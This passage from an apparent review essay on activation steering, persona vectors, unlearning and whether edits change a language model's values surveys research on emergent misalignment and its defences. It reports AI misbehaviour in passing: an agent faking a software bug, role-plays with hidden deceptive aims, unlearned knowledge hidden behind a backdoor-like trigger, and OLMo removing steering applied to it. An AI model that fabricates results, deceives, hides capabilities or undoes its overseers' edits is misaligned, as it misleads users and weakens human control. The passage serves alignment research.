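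That explanation fits Gemma less well. If detection depended on one "yes" direction, a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger it. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the result and its opposite separately. Both triggered detection in 23 per cent of pairs.

Detecting an injected concept is also a different ability from identifying it. Macar and colleagues traced the two to largely separate mechanisms in different layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts and found that large open models often detect interference but name the wrong concept, such as "apple". Even when a model correctly reports interference, its answer about which concept was injected may be a guess.

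*Latent Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can detect concepts injected earlier in a conversation. It applies the steering only to the earlier text and turns it off before the model answers, so the vector can't directly affect the reply.

### Accepting words the model didn't choose

Lindsey also tested whether an edit can change what a model believes it meant to say. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident when asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say it.

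Lindsey then added the "bread" vector to the activations on the original sentence, before the forced answer. Now the model often said it had meant to write "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, didn't have this effect. The model was apparently checking the word against a record of what it had been about to say, and the edit had falsified that record. The count slightly overstates how often the model was convinced, because it includes answers in which the model claimed the word and then withdrew the claim.

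This experiment involved single words, but it also bears on steered choices. If steering makes Gemma choose the dog-and-cat story over the tips, the edit may leave the same internal traces as an ordinary choice. A model that uses those traces to judge its own intentions would sincerely report that it had wanted the story, and might add that it has always liked dogs. That explanation would be very weak evidence about whether the edit had changed a preference.

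### Asking a steered model about its preferences

Even without steering, models describe their own preferences poorly. *The Quine Test* (2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves and gave these to other models as prompts. Neither 100-word nor 2,000-word descriptions helped the second model reproduce the first one's choices on 110 forced-choice questions. Text helped reliably only when it listed the preferences or stated them as a policy. But a model whose preferences came from an explicit policy could describe them well enough for another model to copy.

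Steering changes what models report about themselves. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models gave numerical ratings of their own states during conversations. Steering along the direction for a state moved its rating significantly the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. But the researchers steered the rating question and the answer as well as the conversation, so the steering may have changed the number directly.

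Steering can also change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered models along directions from different sources and measured both how they described their appetite for risk and what they chose. It scored effects in standard deviations of the effects of control directions. Directions for a general risk-taking disposition changed self-reports beyond the control range in 31 of 40 cases, but not behaviour. Directions made from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 cases, by a median of 42 standard deviations, while the median change in self-reports was 1.8, within the control range. Directions from task instructions affected both, though their effect on behaviour was about a seventh as large as that of the choice-based directions.

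The source of a vector may therefore determine whether asking the model reveals the vector's effect. Gilg and colleagues trained their preference vector on Gemma's choices, so if the risk results carry over, it could greatly change what Gemma chooses while hardly affecting how Gemma describes its tastes. A vector made from descriptions of an adventurous character might instead make the model call itself adventurous while choosing as cautiously as before. In both cases, researchers need to measure the model's choices separately.

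A model's words and actions can conflict within a single reply. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment with steering tools, OLMo removed strong negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns. On one of these turns, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and couldn't say how things were going, then removed the steering.

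## Does the change outlast the intervention?

A steering vector works only while someone is adding it. The weights don't change, so when the researcher stops, the next conversation starts from the old behaviour. Within the same conversation, steering can have lingering effects. The text the model wrote under steering stays in its context, and in Berg and Kaiser's experiment an edit left in the key-value cache shifted a later choice. Both traces disappear when the conversation ends. To make a change last, researchers have to build it into the weights, either by writing the vector there directly or by using it while the model trains.

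### Storing the vector in the weights

Many parts of a network compute Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers called a bias. If a layer adds this result to the residual stream, a developer can replace b with b + αv:

Wx + (b + αv) = (Wx + b) + αv.

The right-hand side is what the layer would have added, plus the steering vector. Some language models have no bias at this point, but a developer can add one.

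Anyone who runs the saved model now gets the steered behaviour. Later layers receive the same numbers as they would under run-time steering, so the outputs are the same, including any incoherence at high strengths. Subtracting αv from the bias restores the original model. Gilg and colleagues raised one task and lowered another in the same prompt, which a constant bias couldn't do because, unlike run-time steering, it has to act on every token. A preference vector stored this way would still affect the evaluations of whichever persona the model was playing.

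A stored bias adds the same vector at the same strength, whatever the text. Fine-tuning can also change the weight matrix W, which Xu and colleagues describe as making the addition depend on the text. The model can therefore learn when to add a direction.

### Steering towards a trait to keep it out

The best-known way to use a direction in training is to steer a model towards evil while it trains, which is meant to stop it from learning to be evil.

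The method uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make one. A model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, once under a prompt to show it and once under a prompt to show its opposite. A judge model discards answers that don't show what the prompt asked for. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, taken over all the tokens of the answers. The procedure is largely automatic and, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

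In preventative steering, the researchers add this vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method that replaces the vector with a written instruction to show the bad trait. The training prompts include this instruction, and the test prompts don't.

Grant and colleagues compared the two on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on evil answers, such as one that recommends gaslighting and isolating a person to make them "more open to different perspectives". The model then wrote 200 new answers with no vector or special prompt, and a judge rated how evil they were from 0 to 100.

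| Defence during training | Moderately evil data | Intensely evil data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 91.7 |
| Steering towards evil | 1.3 | 33.3 |
| Prompts that ask for evil | 2.0 | 31.6 |

A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the model starts at 0 along the evil direction, and the training answers fit best at 5. Without steering, training changes the weights to add 5. If the steering vector adds the 5 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the score is still 0 when the vector is removed. If the vector adds 8, training changes the weights to subtract 3, so the model ends up less evil than it started once the vector is removed.

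The measurements fit this picture fairly well. At the start of ordinary training, the evil data pushed the activations further along the persona vector, and adding the vector reversed that push. After training, the steered model's own activations scored 7.0 lower along the vector than the original model's, while the undefended model's scored 5.7 higher. Training with the vector could even undo a trait the model already had. When Grant and colleagues trained an already intensely evil model on more evil data, steering lowered its final score by 61.0 points compared with the same training without a defence, while the prompts lowered it by only 0.7.

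The vector seems to protect the model more by reversing training's push along the evil direction than by removing the need to move in that direction to fit the data. The textbook gives the second explanation, but it can't be complete, because the vector improved the fit only at low strengths. At the strength in the table, it made the evil answers harder to predict than they were without it, and even higher strengths protected the model better. When Grant and colleagues forced the push along the vector to point away from evil, without any steering, the score after a shorter training run fell from 90.0 to 0.5. But removing the push left the score at 89.6, so the model could learn to be evil without it.

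Steering during training can also suppress harmless habits that the model should be free to learn. In one version of the evil data, every answer was in capital letters. Training produced 99.4 per cent capitals without steering and 50.8 per cent with it. A much stronger vector cut the evil score to 2.8, but settings that strong also blocked the capitals. The method sometimes fails to prevent the harmful trait, too. A hallucination vector lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, and on a Llama model the evil score was still 55.8 with steering, compared with 0.9 with prompts.

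### Removing a concept while the model learns

Researchers can also remove a concept during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a small set of directions from the residual stream every time the model processes a training example. This erases anything the weights write along those directions at the edited layers before it can affect the answer, so strengthening the directions there does not reduce the training loss. The researchers stop the ablation after training.

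Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used this operation to study emergent misalignment, a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Nadaf looked for the source of this behavior in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any such training. He gave the model the same answers twice, once described as coming from a reckless speaker and once from a careful one. The differences in the model's activations gave a few directions corresponding to the kind of speaker, and these were largely similar across four unrelated subjects.

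Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers broadly misaligned. Removing the persona directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Removing the persona directions only at run time, after the bad training had finished, cut misalignment by about a third. The directions apparently mattered more while the misalignment was developing than afterwards, though Nadaf notes that the run-time edit may simply be weaker.

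The zero for emergent misalignment is less impressive because the model doesn't seem to have learned the bad advice either. Its score for the narrow behaviour in the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Both results come from the same alignment ratings, so they aren't independent, and they don't show whether the edit stopped the model from learning the bad advice or only from generalising it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that anything that prevents learning, such as a learning rate of zero, also prevents emergent misalignment.

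They therefore built nine tests in which the training data show a good trait and a bad one together. In one, a model is trained on reckless advice about extreme sports that the researchers translated into French. It should pick up the French but not the misalignment. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and concept ablation did worse. The researchers' own method did better still. It trains a small set of extra weights to show the bad trait, attaches them during the main training, and then discards them. The margins of error are wide, and results varied a lot from test to test.

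The direction of a training edit also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering *away* from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. The calculation above would predict this, because if the data require a score of 5 and the vector contributes −5, the weights have to learn 10. The result comes from one training run per condition on one model, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general rule.

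### Training a model to reflect when interrupted

Gurnee and colleagues tried to add something to a model, rather than keep something out as the methods so far do. Their method, counterfactual reflection training, doesn't edit any activations during training. They had found that Claude reasons with concepts in the J-space, which are those it is disposed to put into words. If so, changing what a model would say if interrupted and asked for its thoughts should also change how it thinks when nobody asks.

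The researchers took ten thousand tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5's training environments, let the model work on each, and interrupted it at a random point with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get good answers, they showed the model twenty principles from the constitution that Anthropic has written for Claude and had it write a few paragraphs of reflection applying them to the task. They then deleted the principles from the examples and trained the model only on the reflections. The training never rewarded or demonstrated an honest next step in the task itself.

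In the tests, nobody interrupted the model. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one by editing the code. Haiku was put in the agent's place and had to write a short progress report. The other test used 100 role-plays whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as overstating a client's legal risk to increase fees. Scores run from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication or disclosing the aim, to 1, for outright deception.

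| | Fabricated bug | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, ethical concepts ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, ethical concepts ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the Jacobian lens's lists before the model had written anything. The last two rows show the results of removing the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second. On the fabricated bugs, the removal undid almost all of the improvement but had no effect on the original model, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

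On the hidden aims, the ablation reduced the trained model's lead over the original model by about a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25. The trained model's deception score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, but the original model became more deceptive too. Most of the improvement from training must therefore depend on something the ablation didn't remove, perhaps ethical concepts missing from the list or changes that the lens doesn't detect.

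In the fabricated-bug result, training permanently changed the weights, and the new weights worked largely by activating certain concepts at run time, much as a researcher might with steering vectors. Unlike a stored bias, the new weights activated these concepts at the right moment, in response to the situation.

### Hidden or removed?

A lasting change in behaviour can leave the old tendency in place. Run-time edits show this most clearly. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing a single feature for French in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but not from understanding it.

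Training can also suppress a behavior without removing the mechanism that produces it. Lee and colleagues found an early example in 2024, when they studied a GPT-2 model that preference training had made less toxic. The vectors that promote toxic words were still in its weights, and the model had mostly learned to avoid activating them.

More recent evidence comes from unlearning, training meant to make a model forget dangerous or private information. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained by various methods to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded in November 2026 that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. The following figures come from a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the models scored close to 25 per cent on a test with four options per question, about what guessing would achieve.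 But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers instead of the letters A to D, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism behind the more general forms of unlearning to a backdoor, in which a trigger in the text switches a model to different behaviour. Here the trigger is the forbidden subject. Such a model still holds the facts, but it scores badly on the test because the subject disrupts its processing. *Erase or Hide?* reports something similar for other common unlearning methods, which create neurons that suppress the knowledge, so it can resurface in later training. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models that passed standard tests of forgetting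 did less well when the researchers changed the questions.

Facts are easier to check than character traits, since a model either ranks the right answer first or doesn't. But traits can also remain undetected. Riché and colleagues tested models trained with inoculation prompts under a range of new prompts, none of which asked for bad behaviour. The trait reappeared under some prompts that resembled the training prompt, and even under some that told the model not to be malicious. The models had apparently learned to show the trait in certain contexts. With their own method, the researchers found no such triggers in the three tests where they looked for them. An automated search found none either, which they call weak evidence that none exist.

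Nadaf also tried three kinds of weight edit to remove the tendency towards misalignment after training, and all three failed. After the most informative of them, steering could bring the misalignment back at the same strength as before, and about 97 per cent of the persona directions had re-formed inside the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. One reason may be that fine-tuning adds little that is new. The persona directions existed before the bad training, and Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A model that has learned to predict text by all sorts of people needs some representation of reckless ones, and training can change when that representation is used without deleting it.

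### Duration, spread and cost

The three approaches have different strengths. The table describes typical effects, since the experiments used different models and tests.

| Method | How long the change lasts | How far it spreads | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at run time | Only while someone applies the edit | To whatever later layers compute from the edited activations | Less coherent text at high strengths, and access to the activations on every run |
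| Steering or ablation during training | Until further training alters it | Mostly to what the model learns in that training, including harmless habits | A training run, and weaker learning of wanted traits |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Until further training alters it | Sometimes to subjects far from the training data | Data and computing time, and damage to other abilities |

Ostermann and colleagues consider reversibility an advantage of steering, particularly in safety-critical uses where an operator may need to switch a behaviour on or off immediately. Reversibility also helps in experiments, because researchers can compare the same model with and without the change. A lasting change is more useful for a product that should behave well whoever uses it, but it is harder to undo if it has side effects.

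Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment, and steering during training is one of several ways to limit this. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five defences, including steering with an evil persona vector and inoculation prompting. They wanted one that prevented broad misalignment while still letting the model learn its narrow task and write coherently. The best overall, which doesn't edit activations, was to mix in ordinary training examples chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them.

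## What would show that a value has changed, and not only behaviour?

If steering along a direction changes what a model chooses, that does not show that the model's values have changed. The direction may affect choices without representing the value behind them. Even if it does represent the value, editing along it may not change the value.

### From steering to values

Suppose an edit makes a model choose to give tips on staying organized rather than tell a story about a dog and a cat. This counts as a changed choice only if the effect remains when the order of the tasks is swapped, random vectors of the same length don't produce it, and the model's text still makes sense.

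To say that the direction carries a value, we also need a reason to think it represents that value inside the model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two principles philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. On the information principle, a state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the right conditions. On the use principle, it represents cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Probes mostly test whether a state meets the information principle, while steering tests whether it meets the use principle.

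A direction can pass both tests without representing a value. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be one the model aims at, believes or is only supposing. Some features may not represent anything. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters its user may mark a habit of flattery, which a model could have without any concept of flattery.

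There may also be no single direction that carries the value. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that all predicted preferences on tasks like those used in training. They do not claim that the preference direction they found is the only one. When they left everyday instructions out of the training tasks, the utilities of the remaining tasks barely changed (correlation 0.93), but the new direction was about 45 degrees away from the old one.

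The last step can fail even if the direction carries the model's evaluation of an option. A car's fuel gauge carries information about the tank, and drivers use it. Pushing the needle to "empty" will make a driver stop for petrol, but it doesn't remove any fuel. Similarly, an edit could lower a model's rating of one task without changing whatever produces its ratings.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model's utility for a task x is

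μ(x) = w₁·o(x) + w₂·f(x),

where o(x) is how orderly the task seems to the model and f(x) is how much fun it seems. The weights w₁ and w₂ are how much the model cares about order and fun, so they play the part of its values. Let w₁ be 1 and w₂ be 2. If the tips score 3 for order and 1 for fun, their utility is 5. If the story scores 0 and 3, its utility is 6. By the earlier rule, P = Φ(difference in utility), the model picks the tips 16 per cent of the time.

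Three different edits would each raise the utility of the tips to 8 and the probability of choosing them to 98 per cent. The first doubles the weight on order. The second makes the tips seem more fun, raising their fun score from 1 to 2.5. The third adds 3 to the utility of whichever task is labelled A, which is the tips when they come first. To tell the edits apart, we can swap the positions of the two tasks and then try a new pair: alphabetising a list (4 for order, 0 for fun) and writing a limerick (0 for order, 2.5 for fun).

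| Edit | Picks tips over story, tips first | Picks tips over story, story first | Picks alphabetising over limerick, limerick first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| More weight on order | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Tips seem more fun | 98% | 98% | 16% |
| Bonus for Task A | 98% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Only the first edit changes what the model cares about, and we need the new pair to tell it apart from the second. A real model may not compute anything like a weighted sum, and if it doesn't, it is less obvious what a change of value would be. Philosophers disagree about this even for people. They have mostly written about desire, but a value is at least something like a standing desire, which a person can have for months without thinking about it.

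### Values as patterns of choice

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire defines it by action. On the simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. But this implies that people who stutter desire to stutter. Michael Smith's version adds belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about.

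If this account is right, fitting utilities to a model's choices comes close to measuring its desires directly. An edit that shifted the whole pattern of choices would then change the model's desires, whatever happened inside the network.

The main objection is that a disposition to act may have nothing to do with wanting. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose nerves make them serve that way. The player is disposed to serve that way but doesn't want to double-fault. In Warren Quinn's thought experiment, Radioman turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in turning them on. A steering vector might similarly make a model always pick the tidy task without giving it any other interest in tidiness.

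Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, argues that such motivation is enough for desire and replies to the Radioman case. Other action-based theories define a desire as a state whose job is to produce the action, whether or not it tends to do so. On this definition, the tennis player's belief about double faults isn't a desire, because causing them isn't its job. For a steered model, we would then have to ask whether training gave the edited state the job of guiding choices.

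### Values as internal states

On a representational account, a value is an internal state with the right content and the right role. Chalmers uses a "thought log" for a chess program to illustrate what a full description would contain. The log includes the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. Editing the judgement could change the move without changing the goal of winning. Chalmers uses "goal" broadly enough to include the goals of thermostats, so that researchers can study a system's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind.

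Researchers can train a probe to read the position in a board game because they know where the pieces are. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to do the same for a model's goals without independent information about what those goals are. Gilg and colleagues used the model's choices as labels, so their internal measure of preference still depends on behaviour.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, base a general objection on this dependence. For example, they contrast believing a claim with accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. Both states can guide action across many subjects and fit with a person's other views, but belief responds to evidence, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A probe that measures the state in one setting is unlikely to tell them apart.

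Values raise the same problem. A student assigned one side of a debate will keep choosing arguments for that side, and a probe trained on those choices would find a consistent preference. We learn whether the student cares about the cause by watching what they do after the debate. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary a model's prompt, conversation history, available tools and training before attributing mental states to the model.

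People who agree that desires are internal states also disagree about what role makes a state a desire. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to seem good to you. This is similar to the evaluative representation that Gilg and colleagues looked for. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that directs attention, so that we keep thinking of something in a favourable light. On that view, changing which concepts are active in a model could be part of changing its desires.

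Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with mechanisms that drive learning from reward. Most deployed language models have fixed weights and don't learn this way while they run. On a strict reading of Schroeder's theory, they would have few desires for a run-time edit to change.

### Values as the best explanation of behaviour

In 1974 David Lewis imagined trying to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had proposed a similar project that started from behaviour alone. Interpretationists hold that you have a desire just if such a project would attribute it to you if it went well, and that there is nothing more to having it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, explains the idea with an Ideal Interpreter whose judgements about a person's desires can't be wrong. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman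 and Mahowald, 2024) describes the view as one on which desires depend on patterns in behaviour as a whole, and a desire doesn't have to correspond to a particular internal state.

Goldstein and Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* They regard the desires it attributes to models as real, rather than as a convenient fiction. Goldstein compares them to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology includes them. In the same way, a model has a desire if the best theory of its behaviour includes that desire.

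A model's behaviour has to be stable enough for such a theory to explain anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat this stability as the key question in deciding whether language models have goals. They argue that the models meet the main conditions for internal representation, but find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

A difficulty for this account is that, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and desires to the agent. A model that chooses tips rather than stories might value order, or it might value stories and believe that choosing tips will produce more of them. Wilder proposes requiring a standard of rationality, so that we attribute the beliefs a reasonable agent would form from the same information, but neither people nor models fully meet that standard.

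In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. What it says could fit a rich set of desires, though it only searches a list. Anyone who denies that the machine wants anything thinks that the internal process matters, and will also want to know how a steering vector produced its effect.

### Values that belong to a persona

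So far we have assumed that the network itself has the values. According to Anthropic's 2026 persona selection model, training on a huge range of text teaches a network to predict what many kinds of character would write, and later training makes the assistant the default character. Preferences would then belong to a character the network produces.

Chalmers reaches a related view by elimination, concluding that a user is talking to the thread of conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarises his argument. The user can't be talking to the weights, which are only numbers until a computer runs them, or to a particular machine, because one machine handles many chats and a chat can move between machines. A provider can even switch to a different model partway through without seeming to end the exchange. Goldstein and Lederman likewise treat each conversation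 as roughly its own agent.

If values belong to the personas a model adopts, steering can change the model's choices either by changing a persona's values or by replacing that persona with another. When an actor switches from playing Hamlet to playing Falstaff, Hamlet's values stay the same. To show that a value changed, researchers would have to show that the same persona was present before and after the edit.

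To know whether an edit has changed a character's values or replaced the character with another, we need a way to tell characters apart, and none is generally accepted. Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that researchers use role-play terms in many different and possibly contradictory ways. If every difference in values makes a different character, no edit could change a character's values. But if a character can survive large changes, we need to know what makes it the same character. Wilder asks a version of this question about the network alone, the network with its instructions, and the network with a whole conversation.

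### Three hard cases

A man who has always been careful with money might gamble heavily while taking a medicine. His dispositions to act have changed, so on a simple dispositional account his desires have changed too, until the medicine wears off. On the representational account, it matters whether the medicine made gambling seem more attractive or only weakened his ability to resist an attraction he already felt.

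An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that choices can change more than desires do. A person may be more willing to help a child they care about when they are cheerful and awake than when they are gloomy or sleepy, although they presumably want the child to do well just as much. An interpretationist can allow for this by looking at the person's behaviour over a longer period.

Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug but wishes the craving didn't move him, shows how a desire can conflict with a value. Lewis proposed that valuing something is desiring to desire it. By that definition, the gambler could have a new desire and his old values if he wished he didn't want to gamble. Knowing that the medicine caused the change doesn't settle whether his values changed, since values must have some cause and a physical cause could change them.

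Chalmers says that a neural network's attitudes active at a given moment would be in its activations, and its standing attitudes in its weights. Steering a model for one conversation could therefore change its active desires but not its standing ones. If the conversation is the agent, though, an edit that lasts from the first token to the last is present for the agent's whole existence. It would be odd to deny that this agent had a value because agents in other conversations lack it. But the edit wouldn't have changed the agent's values, because the agent never had any others.

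In the third case, steering makes a model choose risky options, but it still says that caution matters most. For someone who defines values by choice, the risky choices are enough to show that the value has changed. On a representational account, different internal states may produce the choices and the statements, and the edit may have changed only one of them. An interpretationist has to explain both kinds of behaviour together. The model might be insincere, mistaken about itself or weak-willed, or its behaviour might be too inconsistent to justify attributing any value to it. Friedman and Duede note that models' reports about their own processing are often misleading, so the statements alone are poor evidence that the model still values caution.

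### Six tests

The accounts agree on some of the evidence researchers should look for and disagree on the rest. The table uses the example of an edit meant to increase how much a model values order. Each test compares the edited model with the unedited model and with the same model edited using random vectors of the same length.

| Test | What would count as passing | Needed if a value is |
|---|---|---|
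| Breadth across situations | The model favours order in advice, planning and tool use, including in tasks unlike those used to make the vector | A pattern of choice, or the best explanation of behaviour |
| Correct consequences | It rejects a tidy-looking option when told that the option will create a mess, and accepts a messy step that leads to order | An internal state, or a pattern of choice guided by belief |
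| Fit with related values | Related values change in a sensible way, and choices among many options don't run in circles | The best explanation of behaviour |
| Persistence | The preference remains after the edit stops, or after training builds it in | A standing state of the network. If it belongs to a conversation, lasting to the end is enough |
| Stability | It survives opposing arguments, higher stakes and, where relevant, a change of persona | A standing tendency of any kind. A change of persona matters only if the network is what has the value |
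| Agreement with the model's own account | Its descriptions of its priorities match its new choices, and it would keep the change if it could | The best explanation of words and actions together, or a desire to have certain desires |

For the second test, researchers need situations in which valuing order and favouring orderly words lead to different choices. Chalmers gives an example with beliefs, in which researchers edited a network trained on the board game Othello to represent a black tile as white, and its moves then suited the changed board. Edits to facts can be more fragile. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". The register edit by Shih and colleagues had the right consequences, since the model applied the next move to the edited state.

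For values, the third test also needs a standard for what counts as sensible. Schwartz's circle is one such standard, but it describes people. Wilder's requirement of rationality is less specific to humans, though it gives little guidance on whether a model that cares more about order should care less about adventure.

The last test has to compare more than the model's words. An edit could make the model say "I value order" as easily as it makes the model choose tidy options, and the two would then agree only because the edit produced both. Researchers could instead ask for the description while the edit is off, showing the model a record of its steered choices and asking whether it endorses them. They could also give it a way to remove the edit, as Berg and Kaiser did with OLMo. If the model endorsed the choices and left the edit in place, that would be some evidence of a desire to have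 the desire. But a model that keeps the edit while it is active may do so only because of the edit, so the unedited model should make the same decision in advance.
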